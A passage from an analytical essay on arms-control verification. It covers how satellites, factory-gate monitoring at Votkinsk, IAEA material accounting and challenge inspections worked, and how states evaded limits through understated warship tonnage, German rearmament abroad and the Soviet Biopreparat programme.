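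The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how, by 1968, analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had started no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. This claim is harder to support than a sighting, because it requires photographs of every place where a complex might be. Analysts could make it because the complexes, like missile-defence sites, were large and took a long time to build. This visibility probably helped make the numerical limits of 1972 possible, as did the clearer differences between missiles and space rockets.

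Quality was much harder to check. According to a declassified study in the archive of the US National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, the number of launchers is easier to verify than the type of warhead on them. A photograph of a silo does not show whether its missile carries one warhead or several.

American officials considered a ban on testing missiles with multiple warheads, which could have covered any test that released several objects in space. But American spy satellites also released film capsules in space, and a new type, HEXAGON, would carry four. Lew Allen, an NRO officer, reported that no one could reliably tell a capsule from a warhead by its weight, drag, timing or propulsion. Perry records that the United States kept multiple warheads out of the 1972 limits because it could not verify them.

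Mobile weapons caused a different problem because a satellite has to find them again each time. The NRO estimated that, in the worst case, it would need six HEXAGON launches a year instead of four, at an extra cost of 96 million dollars. The additional satellites would photograph built-up areas twice every six months to look for mobile missile defences.

The ABM Treaty also raised the question of whether the Soviet Union could secretly turn its anti-aircraft missiles into missile defences. The United States responded by announcing which tests it would treat as evidence of this, such as firing an anti-aircraft missile at a re-entry vehicle. American sensors could detect such tests more easily than a change inside a missile. Allen still thought that a disguised programme would be difficult to identify, and NRO officers repeatedly tried to moderate the negotiators' optimism about what satellites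 could do.

Satellites were weakest at watching production itself. Perry estimated that a new intercontinental missile took four to eight years to develop and deploy, but much of the early work happened indoors, where only intercepted messages, spies or defectors were likely to reveal it. The clearest sign satellites could see came when crews began to dig silos. Perry expected cruise missiles and mobile missiles to give less warning because a state could deploy them without "rearranging large chunks of landscape". So the superpowers' 1972 limits relied more on observing deployment than production.

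### Why the treaties protected satellites

A limit that depends on satellites fails if the other side can blind them or cover whatever they photograph. In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each party therefore promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. The United States had proposed the rule on interference, and the Soviet Union accepted it partly to protect its own satellites.

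The rules also made evidence easier to interpret. A state may hide a factory for many reasons, including ordinary military secrecy. Once it has promised not to hide certain things, new concealment gives other states reason to complain even if nobody can see what is hidden. Perry worried most about ambiguous cases, such as a satellite that stopped working for apparently natural reasons and left a gap in coverage.

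The promise on concealment did not require either side to change its existing practices for building, assembling or overhauling weapons, so work already done under a roof could stay there. Perry also reports that Soviet concealment increased after 1968 and became more widespread after 1972, probably because the Soviets had learned how good the American cameras were. His study deserves some caution because it looked for ways verification might fail and did not go through his institute's usual review. He also acknowledged that a Soviet attempt to break out of the limits might seem unlikely.

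Satellites were also hard to use as evidence because neither government wanted to discuss them openly. In 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed a separate, public satellite for checking treaties, partly so that the United States could challenge a violation without exposing its secret satellites. The U.S. government did not take up the idea.

### When better sensors are unwelcome

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) argues that better sensors make arms limits easier to agree on mainly when a state can use them without its rival's consent. A better satellite lets a government check more, and the rival has little extra to lose by signing, because the satellite would photograph its bases anyway. A device that must be placed inside the rival's factories is subject to the transparency–security trade-off, so the more it can detect, the more reason the rival has to refuse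 it.

Vaynman's answer is demonstrable control, her term for the host's ability to limit what a device collects and confirm that the limit works. A fixed camera with a known resolution can meet this standard. Human inspectors meet it only partly, because the host can't stop them from looking around or find out what they remember. An advanced device may do worse than either if its owner keeps its workings secret.

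She therefore expects small satellites to help arms control, and drones to help only when they watch from outside. She expects AI analysis to make agreements less likely, because a host cannot tell what an algorithm might infer from the data it hands over. Apart from satellites, these technologies had almost never been used to verify treaties when she wrote, so her conclusions rest more on reasoning than on cases.

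A treaty can expose a state slightly more than satellites alone would. The Soviet Union gave up some of its freedom to hide missiles when it accepted Article XII. Vaynman allows that such promises add some risk, though only indirectly. The growth of Soviet concealment also suggests that a state may respond to better cameras by hiding more, whatever it has promised.

A government that finds a violation with a secret satellite can now often support its case with a commercial satellite image that anyone can buy, without revealing what its own satellite can do. In 1979 members of Congress asked whether the United States could still verify SALT II, because the Soviet Union might have obtained such details about American satellites. In 2020 one company was selling images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, close to what American spy satellites achieved in 1970. Outsiders now use such images to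 follow the construction of data centres.

### A checklist for observable production

These cases suggest five questions for a government that wants to know whether it could watch a weapon's production from outside.

| Question | Easier to observe | Harder to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Size: can an outsider see a single unit? | A battleship on a slipway | A missile inside a closed factory |
| Duration: how long does the work stay visible? | Years of work on a hull | A quick switch from airliners to bombers |
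| Sites: how many places could do the work? | A few large shipyards | The 7,000 factories that the Allies tried to stop from making arms in Germany |
| Inputs: does the work need anything unusual? | Heavy armour and very large guns | Engines that civilian aircraft also use |
| Warning: does it come early enough before breakout? | *Yamato*, which attachés reported almost four years before it entered service | A mobile missile that needs no visible construction |

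Satellites are more likely to photograph work that stays visible for longer. Suppose a satellite photographs a site every three months and cloud spoils half of the pictures. If the work is visible for eighteen months, there are six chances, and the probability of at least one clear picture is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98 per cent. If it is visible for only three months, the probability is 50 per cent. This calculation assumes that each failure is independent, which is not true of a roof because it spoils every picture. Even a long project may therefore go unseen if the builder can keep it covered.

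Unusual inputs can reveal a project early, but their absence is poor evidence that nothing is happening. The Soviet attaché's mistake about lathes shows how easily an analyst can underestimate what a rival's factories can do.

The question about warning decides whether the other answers are good enough. Warning time should be counted from when a government is convinced enough to act, which may be long after the first sighting. The Secure World Foundation points out in *Space and Verification* that other major powers will not accept serious limits in space that they cannot check themselves. Each party therefore has to answer the questions for its own satellites and spies, and the party with the weakest intelligence-gathering may determine what they can agree to limit.

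## Inspecting without exposing other secrets

When watching from outside is not enough, a government has to ask its rival for access. The main inspection methods differ a good deal in how much they expose beyond what inspectors need to check.

| Method | What it can detect | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A mismatch between what a state reports and what others find | The location of important sites |
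| Baseline inspections | Errors in the opening count | The layout and routine of military bases |
| Continuous watch at factory gates | Banned items leaving a known plant | How many permitted items the plant makes, and their size |
| Seals | Someone opening a container or room between visits | Very little |
| Material accounting | Material missing from a declared plant | How much the plant processes and how well it runs |
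| Visits to suspect sites | Undeclared work, if inspectors go to the right place | Anything else kept there |

These methods depend on one another. A declaration gives inspectors figures, which they check at the start in a baseline inspection. A seal, which is a tag that nobody can remove without leaving a trace, then saves them from examining the same container again, but it gives no assurance about anything they haven't already examined.

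Declarations reveal more than they seem to, because a list of weapons sites can also serve as a list of targets. States have accepted this risk more often than one might expect. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. States have found it much harder to agree on visits to suspect sites.

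### Washington rejects its own proposal

In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, with almost free access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it believed the Americans would use the inspections to study its other weapons. The United States made a similar proposal in March 1987, and the Soviets surprised it by accepting, according to the National Security Archive (2019). When George Shultz raised verification in Moscow that April, Mikhail Gorbachev offered more extensive inspections than the United States was prepared for. Coe and Vaynman explain that Soviet political leaders had come to think their generals were protecting waste and incompetence more than real military secrets.

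American officials now had to consider letting Soviet inspectors into American factories. Time reported that summer that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies were resisting the American proposal because they feared Moscow would agree to it. A Pentagon official said that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Some hard-liners had supported strict inspections because they hoped the Soviets would reject them and the treaty would fail.

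In August 1987 the United States proposed a smaller verification plan, with far fewer surprise inspections and no inspectors stationed at missile plants. The State Department explained that Gorbachev had just agreed to eliminate the missiles completely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. The earlier plan would have let each side keep 100 warheads, so inspectors would have had to count new missiles as they left the factory. A total ban would end production. In an interview the same day, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger gave a different reason, that the Soviets might use inspections to acquire American technology.

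Both reasons were probably genuine, but the fear of spying clearly mattered. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, said so a week after the leaders signed the treaty, in a speech reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets had hidden no missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States was not in American interests.

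Nitze used the same test of military significance to argue that the United States could do without the guarantee. He reasoned that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train crews for them or maintain their bases without American intelligence noticing, and that without tests, trained crews and maintained bases, the missiles would not be a useful force.

The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s, the main missile that the treaty banned. A newspaper report from February 1988, in the same CIA file, describes a dispute at the Pentagon over whether the Defense Intelligence Agency should lower its own estimate of the total. Inspectors could confirm the number of missiles at the declared sites, but not whether there were more elsewhere.

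### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The decision to leave out factory monitoring lasted about three months. The Soviet Union assembled the SS-20 at Votkinsk, near the Urals, in the same plant as the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover. The first stages of the two missiles were practically identical. This came out only in the last weeks of the talks, according to Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2016), and could have wrecked the treaty. Satellite images could not distinguish the missiles, so the Soviets might have gone on making SS-20s and shipped them as SS-25s.

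The United States therefore demanded permanent monitoring of the plant and offered to accept the same in return. A senior American official said the Soviets "thought we were just bluffing" and gave in only at the end, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987).

Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check what came out, but they could not go in. The Americans went to Votkinsk in July 1988. The Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where an American company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, set out what the Americans could do at Votkinsk:

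1. The Soviets declared any shipment large and heavy enough to be an SS-20 or its longest stage before it reached the gate.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle, and had to let it go if it was too small or too light.
3. If a vehicle was big enough but the Soviets said it held no such missile, they had to prove it.
4. If they said it did hold a large missile, the inspectors could measure the canister and make an image of the contents.
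5. Eight times a year, the inspectors could have a canister opened and look at the missile inside.

The image only had to show whether a missile was an SS-20 or an SS-25. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of a history of the inspections. An X-ray could measure that 20-centimetre difference without showing the Americans how the SS-25 was designed, which suited both governments better than a tour of the factory. Coe and Vaynman credit the United States with the idea, but according to that history, Soviet negotiators proposed the imaging.

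Monitoring the plant still revealed information about missiles the treaty did not limit. The inspectors' monthly report counted the large missiles that left the plant, so the Americans learned roughly how many SS-25s the Soviet Union was producing. The Soviets also restricted what the inspectors could see outside working hours. Phyllis Sanders, the Americans' nurse from 1991, wrote that 30 people lived on about two and a half acres, had to ask a day ahead to leave, and always went out with an escort.

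The X-ray machine, CargoScan, was not ready until January 1990, eighteen months after the first inspectors arrived. The following month, Soviet officials objected to the storage of its data on magnetic tape, the operating procedures and the radiation safety rules. On 1 March a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets refused to let it be scanned. It sat in a building in the American compound for eight days, under constant watch, until plant officials announced that they were taking it away. They opened its canister for the inspectors before removing it, but two more missiles left that day without a scan, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

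James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to his Soviet counterpart. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), this was thought to be the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then. American and Soviet experts spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the machine less useful, and the scans began before the end of March. It helped that the inspectors could still check during the dispute by asking to see inside a canister.

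The Soviet objection to the tapes is understandable, because a stored X-ray image can contain much more than the length of one stage. Little, Weber and Wilson (2015), in *Cooperative Verification Using Radiography Behind an Information Barrier*, describe a later solution. A computer analyses the image behind an "information barrier", so inspectors see only whether the object is what the host says it is. Both sides must trust the computer. The host needs to know that it keeps no secret copy of the image, and the inspectors need to know that the host hasn't rigged it to approve everything. Baker recommends developing similarly private methods for inspecting AI chips.

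The INF negotiators used size to protect secrets at military bases as well. On short-notice visits, inspectors could look inside a room, container or vehicle only if it was big enough to hold a banned item. If they found a large object under a cover, the host had to satisfy them that it was not a missile, for example by lifting part of the cover or weighing the object. They could make these visits only to places that held, or had once held, missiles or equipment covered by the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*.

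By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The inspections worked well for what they covered, but watching one gate would have been much less useful if many factories could have assembled an SS-20.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Unlike a missile, plutonium could be carried out of a plant unnoticed, a few grams at a time, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear plants much as an auditor checks a bank. Under these safeguards, a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors return regularly to measure it, confirm the layout of the plants and service the cameras and seals. According to Baker, the checks follow the material because getting it is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

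For each plant and period, the inspectors work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 220 left. If the inspectors measure only 212, then 8 kilograms are missing.

That would be serious, because the IAEA defines 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA also bases its detection deadlines on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for natural or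 low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to process much further. These deadlines apply the timing test for verification, with the conversion time as the breakout time.

The accounts are never exact. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Its owner could remove enough for several bombs without exceeding the normal margin of error. Inspectors reduce this risk by taking stock more often and using cameras and seals to show whether anyone moved material between measurements. Accounting alone works much better at a small plant, or at a power reactor, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies.

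### How many sites to visit

A country may have more declared sites than inspectors can visit, and each visit reveals some of the host's secrets. Inspectors can reduce both problems by visiting a random sample of the sites.

Suppose that 5 of 100 declared sites are in violation and inspectors visit 20. They miss all the violations only if the five sites are all among the 80 they did not visit. The probability of that is:

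80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

They therefore have about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 45 visits the probability of missing all five falls to about 0.05, so the chance of success rises to about 95 per cent. The result depends heavily on how widespread the cheating is:

| Sites in violation, out of 100 | Chance of finding one with 20 visits | Chance of finding one with 45 visits |
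|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | Over 99% |

Random visits are much more likely to catch a state that cheats at many sites than one that cheats at a single site. The table also assumes that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit the site. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance that 20 visits will detect cheating when five sites are in violation falls from 68 to 41 per cent.

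The same calculation suggests why the Americans wanted to X-ray missiles at Votkinsk as well as look inside a few canisters. If 100 missiles had left the plant in a year and five had been SS-20s, opening eight canisters at random would have given inspectors only about a 35 per cent chance of finding an SS-20.

The calculation holds only for sites on the list. If a state puts its five secret plants at sites it has not declared, inspectors can visit all 100 declared sites and find nothing. If it leaves one of the five on the list and hides the other four, 20 visits have a 20 per cent chance of finding that one. A government that expects random inspections therefore has good reason to cheat at undeclared sites. Cheating there is more expensive, because the government has to build separate plants and supply them secretly, but inspectors need another way to find those plants.

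### Iraq before 1991

Iraq did this. It put its research reactors under IAEA safeguards and secretly pursued a weapon after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured Iraqi records, describes how Saddam Hussein told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help in case it alerted intelligence agencies. By January 1986 they had separated uranium isotopes, the basic step in enrichment. In 1987 Iraq formed a group to build a bomb at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre that also housed its research reactors.

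The inspectors had been checking the material Iraq declared, and Iraq had not declared the secret programme. Foreign intelligence agencies did little better. Israel first heard about the secret enrichment in 1989, and the United States discovered the full extent of the programme only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the IAEA, called the agency of that time "a beat cop with a blindfold". Two historians of the programme think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

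The IAEA's main answer was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that it approved in 1997. A state that accepts it declares its nuclear material and much else, including its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, factories that make centrifuge parts and all the buildings at its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces. Even tiny particles of enriched uranium can show that somebody has processed it. The IAEA can also follow up information from national intelligence agencies, and the protocol makes it politically easier to ask for access to a suspect site.

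Iraqi officials understood how much such traces could reveal. After the Gulf War, they gutted their centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya, removed the topsoil, and rebuilt the laboratory without detectable traces of enriched uranium.

Baker found no known major failure by the IAEA in countries with an Additional Protocol, whereas the older system had repeatedly missed undeclared plants. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because few states under the protocol are known to have attempted a serious violation, a successful one would not appear in the record, and a state that plans to cheat can decline to sign.

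### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers in Iraq. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and it tied economic sanctions to Iraq's cooperation. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme and a new commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest.

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, along with the records. It planned to declare only what the UN already knew about and get the sanctions lifted quickly. The two sides in the INF Treaty had invited each other to watch as they destroyed their missiles, but Iraq had no witnesses, so it could not prove what it had done when it later told the truth.

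In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and a leading figure in the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraqi officials hurriedly left boxes of hidden documents at a chicken farm he owned and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to disclose what Iraq had hidden, but at the time the episode convinced Western governments that Iraq was very good at hiding things. UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq concealed its weapons, and asked to see more military sites and Saddam's palaces.

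The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that no inspector could fully investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. That information was a real danger to him because the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

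In principle, inspectors from a neutral body can avoid this problem by telling other governments only whether the host is complying. UNSCOM was an international body, but this could not reassure Saddam once he had reason to think its inspectors were working for Washington. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons.

Coe and Vaynman are right that inspectors could have established the facts. The Iraq Survey Group did so after the 2003 invasion, at modest cost and despite an insurgency. But by then Saddam had fallen, so nobody had to weigh the searches against his safety.

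*Sanctions with Inspectors* instead attributes Iraq's resistance mainly to its leaders' doubt that the sanctions would ever end. They had good reason to doubt it. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that the sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998. In this account, the fear that inspections threatened Saddam's rule became important only in the later 1990s, especially after 1998.

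This explanation seems to fit the early years better, when Iraq really was hiding its past programmes. In September 1991, officials tried to stop inspectors leaving a site with documents about nuclear weapons work. The fear for Saddam's security better explains why later disputes centred on palaces and security offices. The two problems also made each other worse. An inspected government may accept some risk in return for a reward, but the United States was asking Saddam to take a large risk for a reward it did not intend to give. Better inspection procedures could have reduced the risk but would not have restored the reward.

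### Managed access to chemical sites

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not want host countries to be able to refuse inspections of suspect sites. By December 1987 the Soviet Union had accepted this in principle, and Nitze listed protecting unrelated secrets among the main problems still to solve. The solution was managed access, which requires the host to admit inspectors but lets it control what they see.

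Any party to the convention can request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The other members of the executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of the council votes to do so within 12 hours. Once the inspectors arrive, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It can ask the inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of searching all of them. It can also limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals relevant to the convention, so that a company need not reveal the recipe for a new drug. If the host refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not breaking the rules.

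Managed access suits chemical weapons because inspectors are looking for something specific that leaves traces. A chemical sample can show whether those traces are present even if most of the equipment in the room is under a sheet. Managing access would be harder at a missile factory or an intelligence headquarters, where what inspectors need to examine may itself be secret.

The delays are a weakness, because the host has up to 108 hours after the team enters the country to let inspectors into the site. They can monitor the vehicles that leave in the meantime, but someone inside could still destroy papers or clean a small laboratory. Large stocks of chemical agent and the equipment to make it would be much harder to remove.

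In the convention's first 25 years, no party requested a challenge inspection. Governments have instead relied on routine inspections of declared sites and on private questions to one another. They have probably held back partly because a request is a public accusation, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and make the suspect look innocent. The procedure may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how well it would work against a government determined to hide something.

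## Recognising how limits are evaded

Governments that cheated on arms limits have usually adapted their methods to what their rivals could see. Navies could not hide a battleship, so some lied about its weight. Germany had foreign inspectors after the First World War, so it moved forbidden work abroad or gave it a civilian name. The Soviet Union faced no inspectors under the Biological Weapons Convention and hid a weapons programme among ordinary laboratories. A government can also prepare to break a limit while still complying, so that it needs less time once it decides to cheat. Governments can also legally build more of a weapon whose numbers a treaty does not limit, as navies did with cruisers in the 1920s, and this requires no secrecy.

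### Warships heavier than declared

Italy, Japan and Germany all understated the weight of large warships.

| Ships | Limit that applied | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorizia*, Italian heavy cruiser, begun 1930 | Washington treaty: 10,000 tons per cruiser | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% |
| *Mogami* class, Japanese cruisers, 1931 programme | The same cap, and Japan's cruiser total under the London treaty of 1930 | 8,500 | About 11,200 | About 31% |
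| *Littorio* class, Italian battleships, begun 1934 | Washington treaty: 35,000 tons per battleship | 35,000 | Over 41,000 | At least 17% |
| *Bismarck* class, German battleships, begun 1936 | Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935, which bound Germany to the other powers' limits | 35,000 | 41,673 | 19% |

The first weight, from Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*, does not show how much of the excess the designers intended, but the other three classes have better records.

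Military Wiki puts the true design weight of the *Mogami* class at 9,500 tons, so Japan planned to exceed its declared figure by about 1,000 tons. The ships weighed 11,169 tons on trials, which slightly overstates the excess because they carried some fuel, which standard displacement leaves out. They were also top-heavy, and firing the guns cracked the welds in the hull. Japan had to widen the ships, which made them two knots slower and left them at 11,200 tons.

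The false figure let Japan plan more ships. According to Navypedia, a naval reference site, Japan could still build 50,955 tons of cruisers by the end of 1936. Its naval staff divided this into six ships, four of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450. The allowance would have covered five ships at the true design weight and only four at the final weight.

Ships often gain weight by accident during construction. But the Washington treaty (copy at the National Library of New Zealand) required a navy to report a new ship's standard displacement again on completion. A navy whose cruiser had accidentally become too heavy therefore had to admit the excess or lie about it.

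Italy made no secret of its new battleships. In November 1934 New Zealand's *Manawatu Standard* repeated a London *Times* report that *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto* would each be 35,000 tons (*Sea Terrors*, 1934). According to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, the designers soon recalculated the weight as 38,600 tons, so Italy knew the ships would break the treaty limit. Italy had acknowledged that limit in a note to the treaty, reproduced by ibiblio, which reserved its right to divide its tonnage as it liked provided that no ship exceeded 35,000 tons.

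The later growth to more than 41,000 tons is weaker evidence of intent. Naval Gazing points out that nearly all the battleships designed under the treaties came out overweight, because navies finished them after the limits had lapsed.

Foreign navies were slow to correct the Italian figure. The American Division of Naval Intelligence's *Littorio Class* (February 1943) still listed the ships at 35,000 tons more than a year after the United States and Italy went to war.

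Germany's deception over *Bismarck* was the most deliberate. When the design came out well above the 35,000-ton limit, the navy considered smaller guns, thinner armour and a different arrangement of turrets. According to NavWeaps, the navy rejected them all, chose to build a ship of about 42,000 tons, and set out to deceive the British and Americans about its size. It reported a draught of 25 feet 11 inches, but the true figure at standard displacement was about 28½ feet.

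Understating the draught by 2.6 feet hid only roughly 4,700 of the 6,700 extra tons, since the ship's other figures imply that each foot accounted for about 1,800 tons. A foreign designer who knew the real length and beam and believed the stated draught would still have calculated about 37,000 tons. Weapons and Warfare reports that some British naval intelligence officers suspected by early 1937 that the figures were false. British and American designers doubted both the draught and the tonnage when Germany launched the ship in February 1939.

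The German navy had expected the limit to rise to 45,000 tons from April 1937, because it was convinced that Japan would reject the London treaty of 1936. The belief that Japan's refusal raised the tonnage limit is a common mistake, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. The refusal released only the limit on guns, and Britain, France and the United States did not raise the tonnage limit to 45,000 until June 1938. Even then, Germany kept to its false figure. At the launch, Hitler described *Bismarck* as built within the limits of the Anglo-German agreement, according to the Admiralty's *Interrogation of Survivors* (1941).

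The extra weight gave Germany a ship with the armour and guns its navy wanted. The Royal Navy concluded that none of its new *King George V* class could defeat *Bismarck* alone, and planned to send battleships against it in groups. Tonnage was only part of the reason. The British had also armed their ships with 14-inch guns to comply with the 1936 treaty, while *Bismarck* had 15-inch guns.

By Naval Gazing's guess, a false draught could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent, and anything larger would look increasingly suspicious. The excess in all four classes is close to or below that figure. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) accepts that building a "10,000-ton" cruiser on 12,000 tons was a substantial advantage, but argues, rightly it seems, that rivals were still better off than if they had faced a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns.

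### Work abroad and under civilian names

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, heavy artillery, military aircraft and submarines. Three Allied control commissions, for the army, navy and air force, had the right to go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) describe what the commissions achieved and what they missed. They wrote for the same institute as Gray and Payne and share its doubts about arms control, but they give the commissions a fair amount of credit.

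Germany destroyed virtually all its tanks, armoured cars and heavy artillery. The arms firm Krupp could make only four types of gun at its German works, along with spare parts for ships. Germany cut its army to 100,000 men, though reportedly only after the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr.

The commissions had too few people to cover the country. They also had to work through a German liaison committee, whose first head was a general strongly opposed to the treaty. Its officers blocked or delayed visits, and staff at the sites almost always knew about a "surprise" inspection in advance. For most of 1923 inspections practically stopped, because Germany refused to admit French and Belgian inspectors while their armies occupied the Ruhr.

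The inspectors still reported in December 1924 that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training volunteers, held too much military equipment and had not properly converted its arms factories. Most of these problems remained when the commissions closed in early 1927, and the League of Nations took over their work but did nothing with it.

Work outside Germany was beyond the inspectors' reach. Krupp developed artillery and tanks at plants it owned in Sweden and the Netherlands. German designers produced submarines through a Dutch firm, and later in Japan, Spain, Finland and Turkey. Spain, Finland and Turkey let Germans run the boats' sea trials, so both German shipbuilders and German sailors gained experience. In the Soviet Union, almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret air base at Lipetsk, where every German aircraft maker tested its prototypes. The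 German and Soviet armies also ran a tank school at Kazan.

Some of this was legal. The treaty banned the import and export of weapons, but it did not forbid German firms to develop or make them in other countries. The Allies had applied the limit to German territory, so Krupp could avoid it by buying a foreign factory.

Inside Germany, civilian labels often served the same purpose. From 1925 Krupp's designers, working under a false name, developed tanks that they called light, medium and heavy tractors. Lufthansa, the state airline founded in 1926, gave cover for testing military aircraft and training their crews. The navy moved some of its offices into civilian ministries. Parts of its coastal observation service belonged to the transport ministry until 1934, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *History of the German Navy 1919–1939*.

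In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, gave the German parliament a long account of the evasions, including the cooperation with the Soviet Union. Koch and colleagues report that the Allies had long known about the rest, and the speech had no effect. The inspectors left the following month, as planned.

Other details became public only after Germany lost the next war, through histories its navy had written. In 1937 a naval captain compiled a secret history of the evasions, *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937). Prosecutors read out its table of contents at the Nuremberg trial (transcript on the website PHDN, 1945). One chapter covers measures that the navy took "behind the back" of its own government between 1923 and 1927. The outline of another naval history dates preparations for a new submarine force to 1920 and records that the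 navy saved 185 guns and mortars for the army. The officers who wrote these histories may have exaggerated, since they wanted credit for defying the treaty, but they had little reason to invent whole projects.

The commissions were probably more successful than this long list suggests. Germany had to pay foreign firms and train its pilots abroad partly because it could not safely do so at home. Once the inspectors had gone, Krupp's secret design office moved back to the main works at Essen, and production of banned weapons began to speed up. Koch and colleagues also judge that no single violation of the 1920s had a dramatic military effect, although together the violations laid the foundations for rearmament in the 1930s.

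### Weapons work inside a permitted industry

Unlike Germany's tanks, a laboratory that studies plague needs very little disguise, because the same microbes and much of the same equipment serve medicine, farming and defence against disease. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and at about that time began a new and much larger weapons programme. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the programme's scientists were to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. One branch, code-named Ferment, worked on diseases of people, and another, Ekology, on diseases of animals and plants.

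Biopreparat was the civilian part of the programme. *Vladimir Pasechnik*, an obituary in the *Guardian* (Wright, 2001), describes it as a network of secret laboratories disguised as a commercial enterprise, with several thousand scientists and technicians. The convention allowed research for peaceful and protective purposes, and without inspections other governments had no routine way to check whether the laboratories were doing only that.

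The first strong outside sign of Soviet biological weapons work was an accidental anthrax outbreak that killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. According to The Spectator (1993), the CIA blamed biological weapons research, and Moscow denied it. The outbreak justified suspicion but could not show how many laboratories there were or what they made.

The West had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but it learned the programme's scale from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992. Chas (2022) reports that the two men disclosed the mass production of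 smallpox virus as a weapon.

After Pasechnik left, Soviet leaders debated what to do and decided to go on hiding the programme, according to the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the offensive work to stop. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials again claimed that the programme had been purely defensive.

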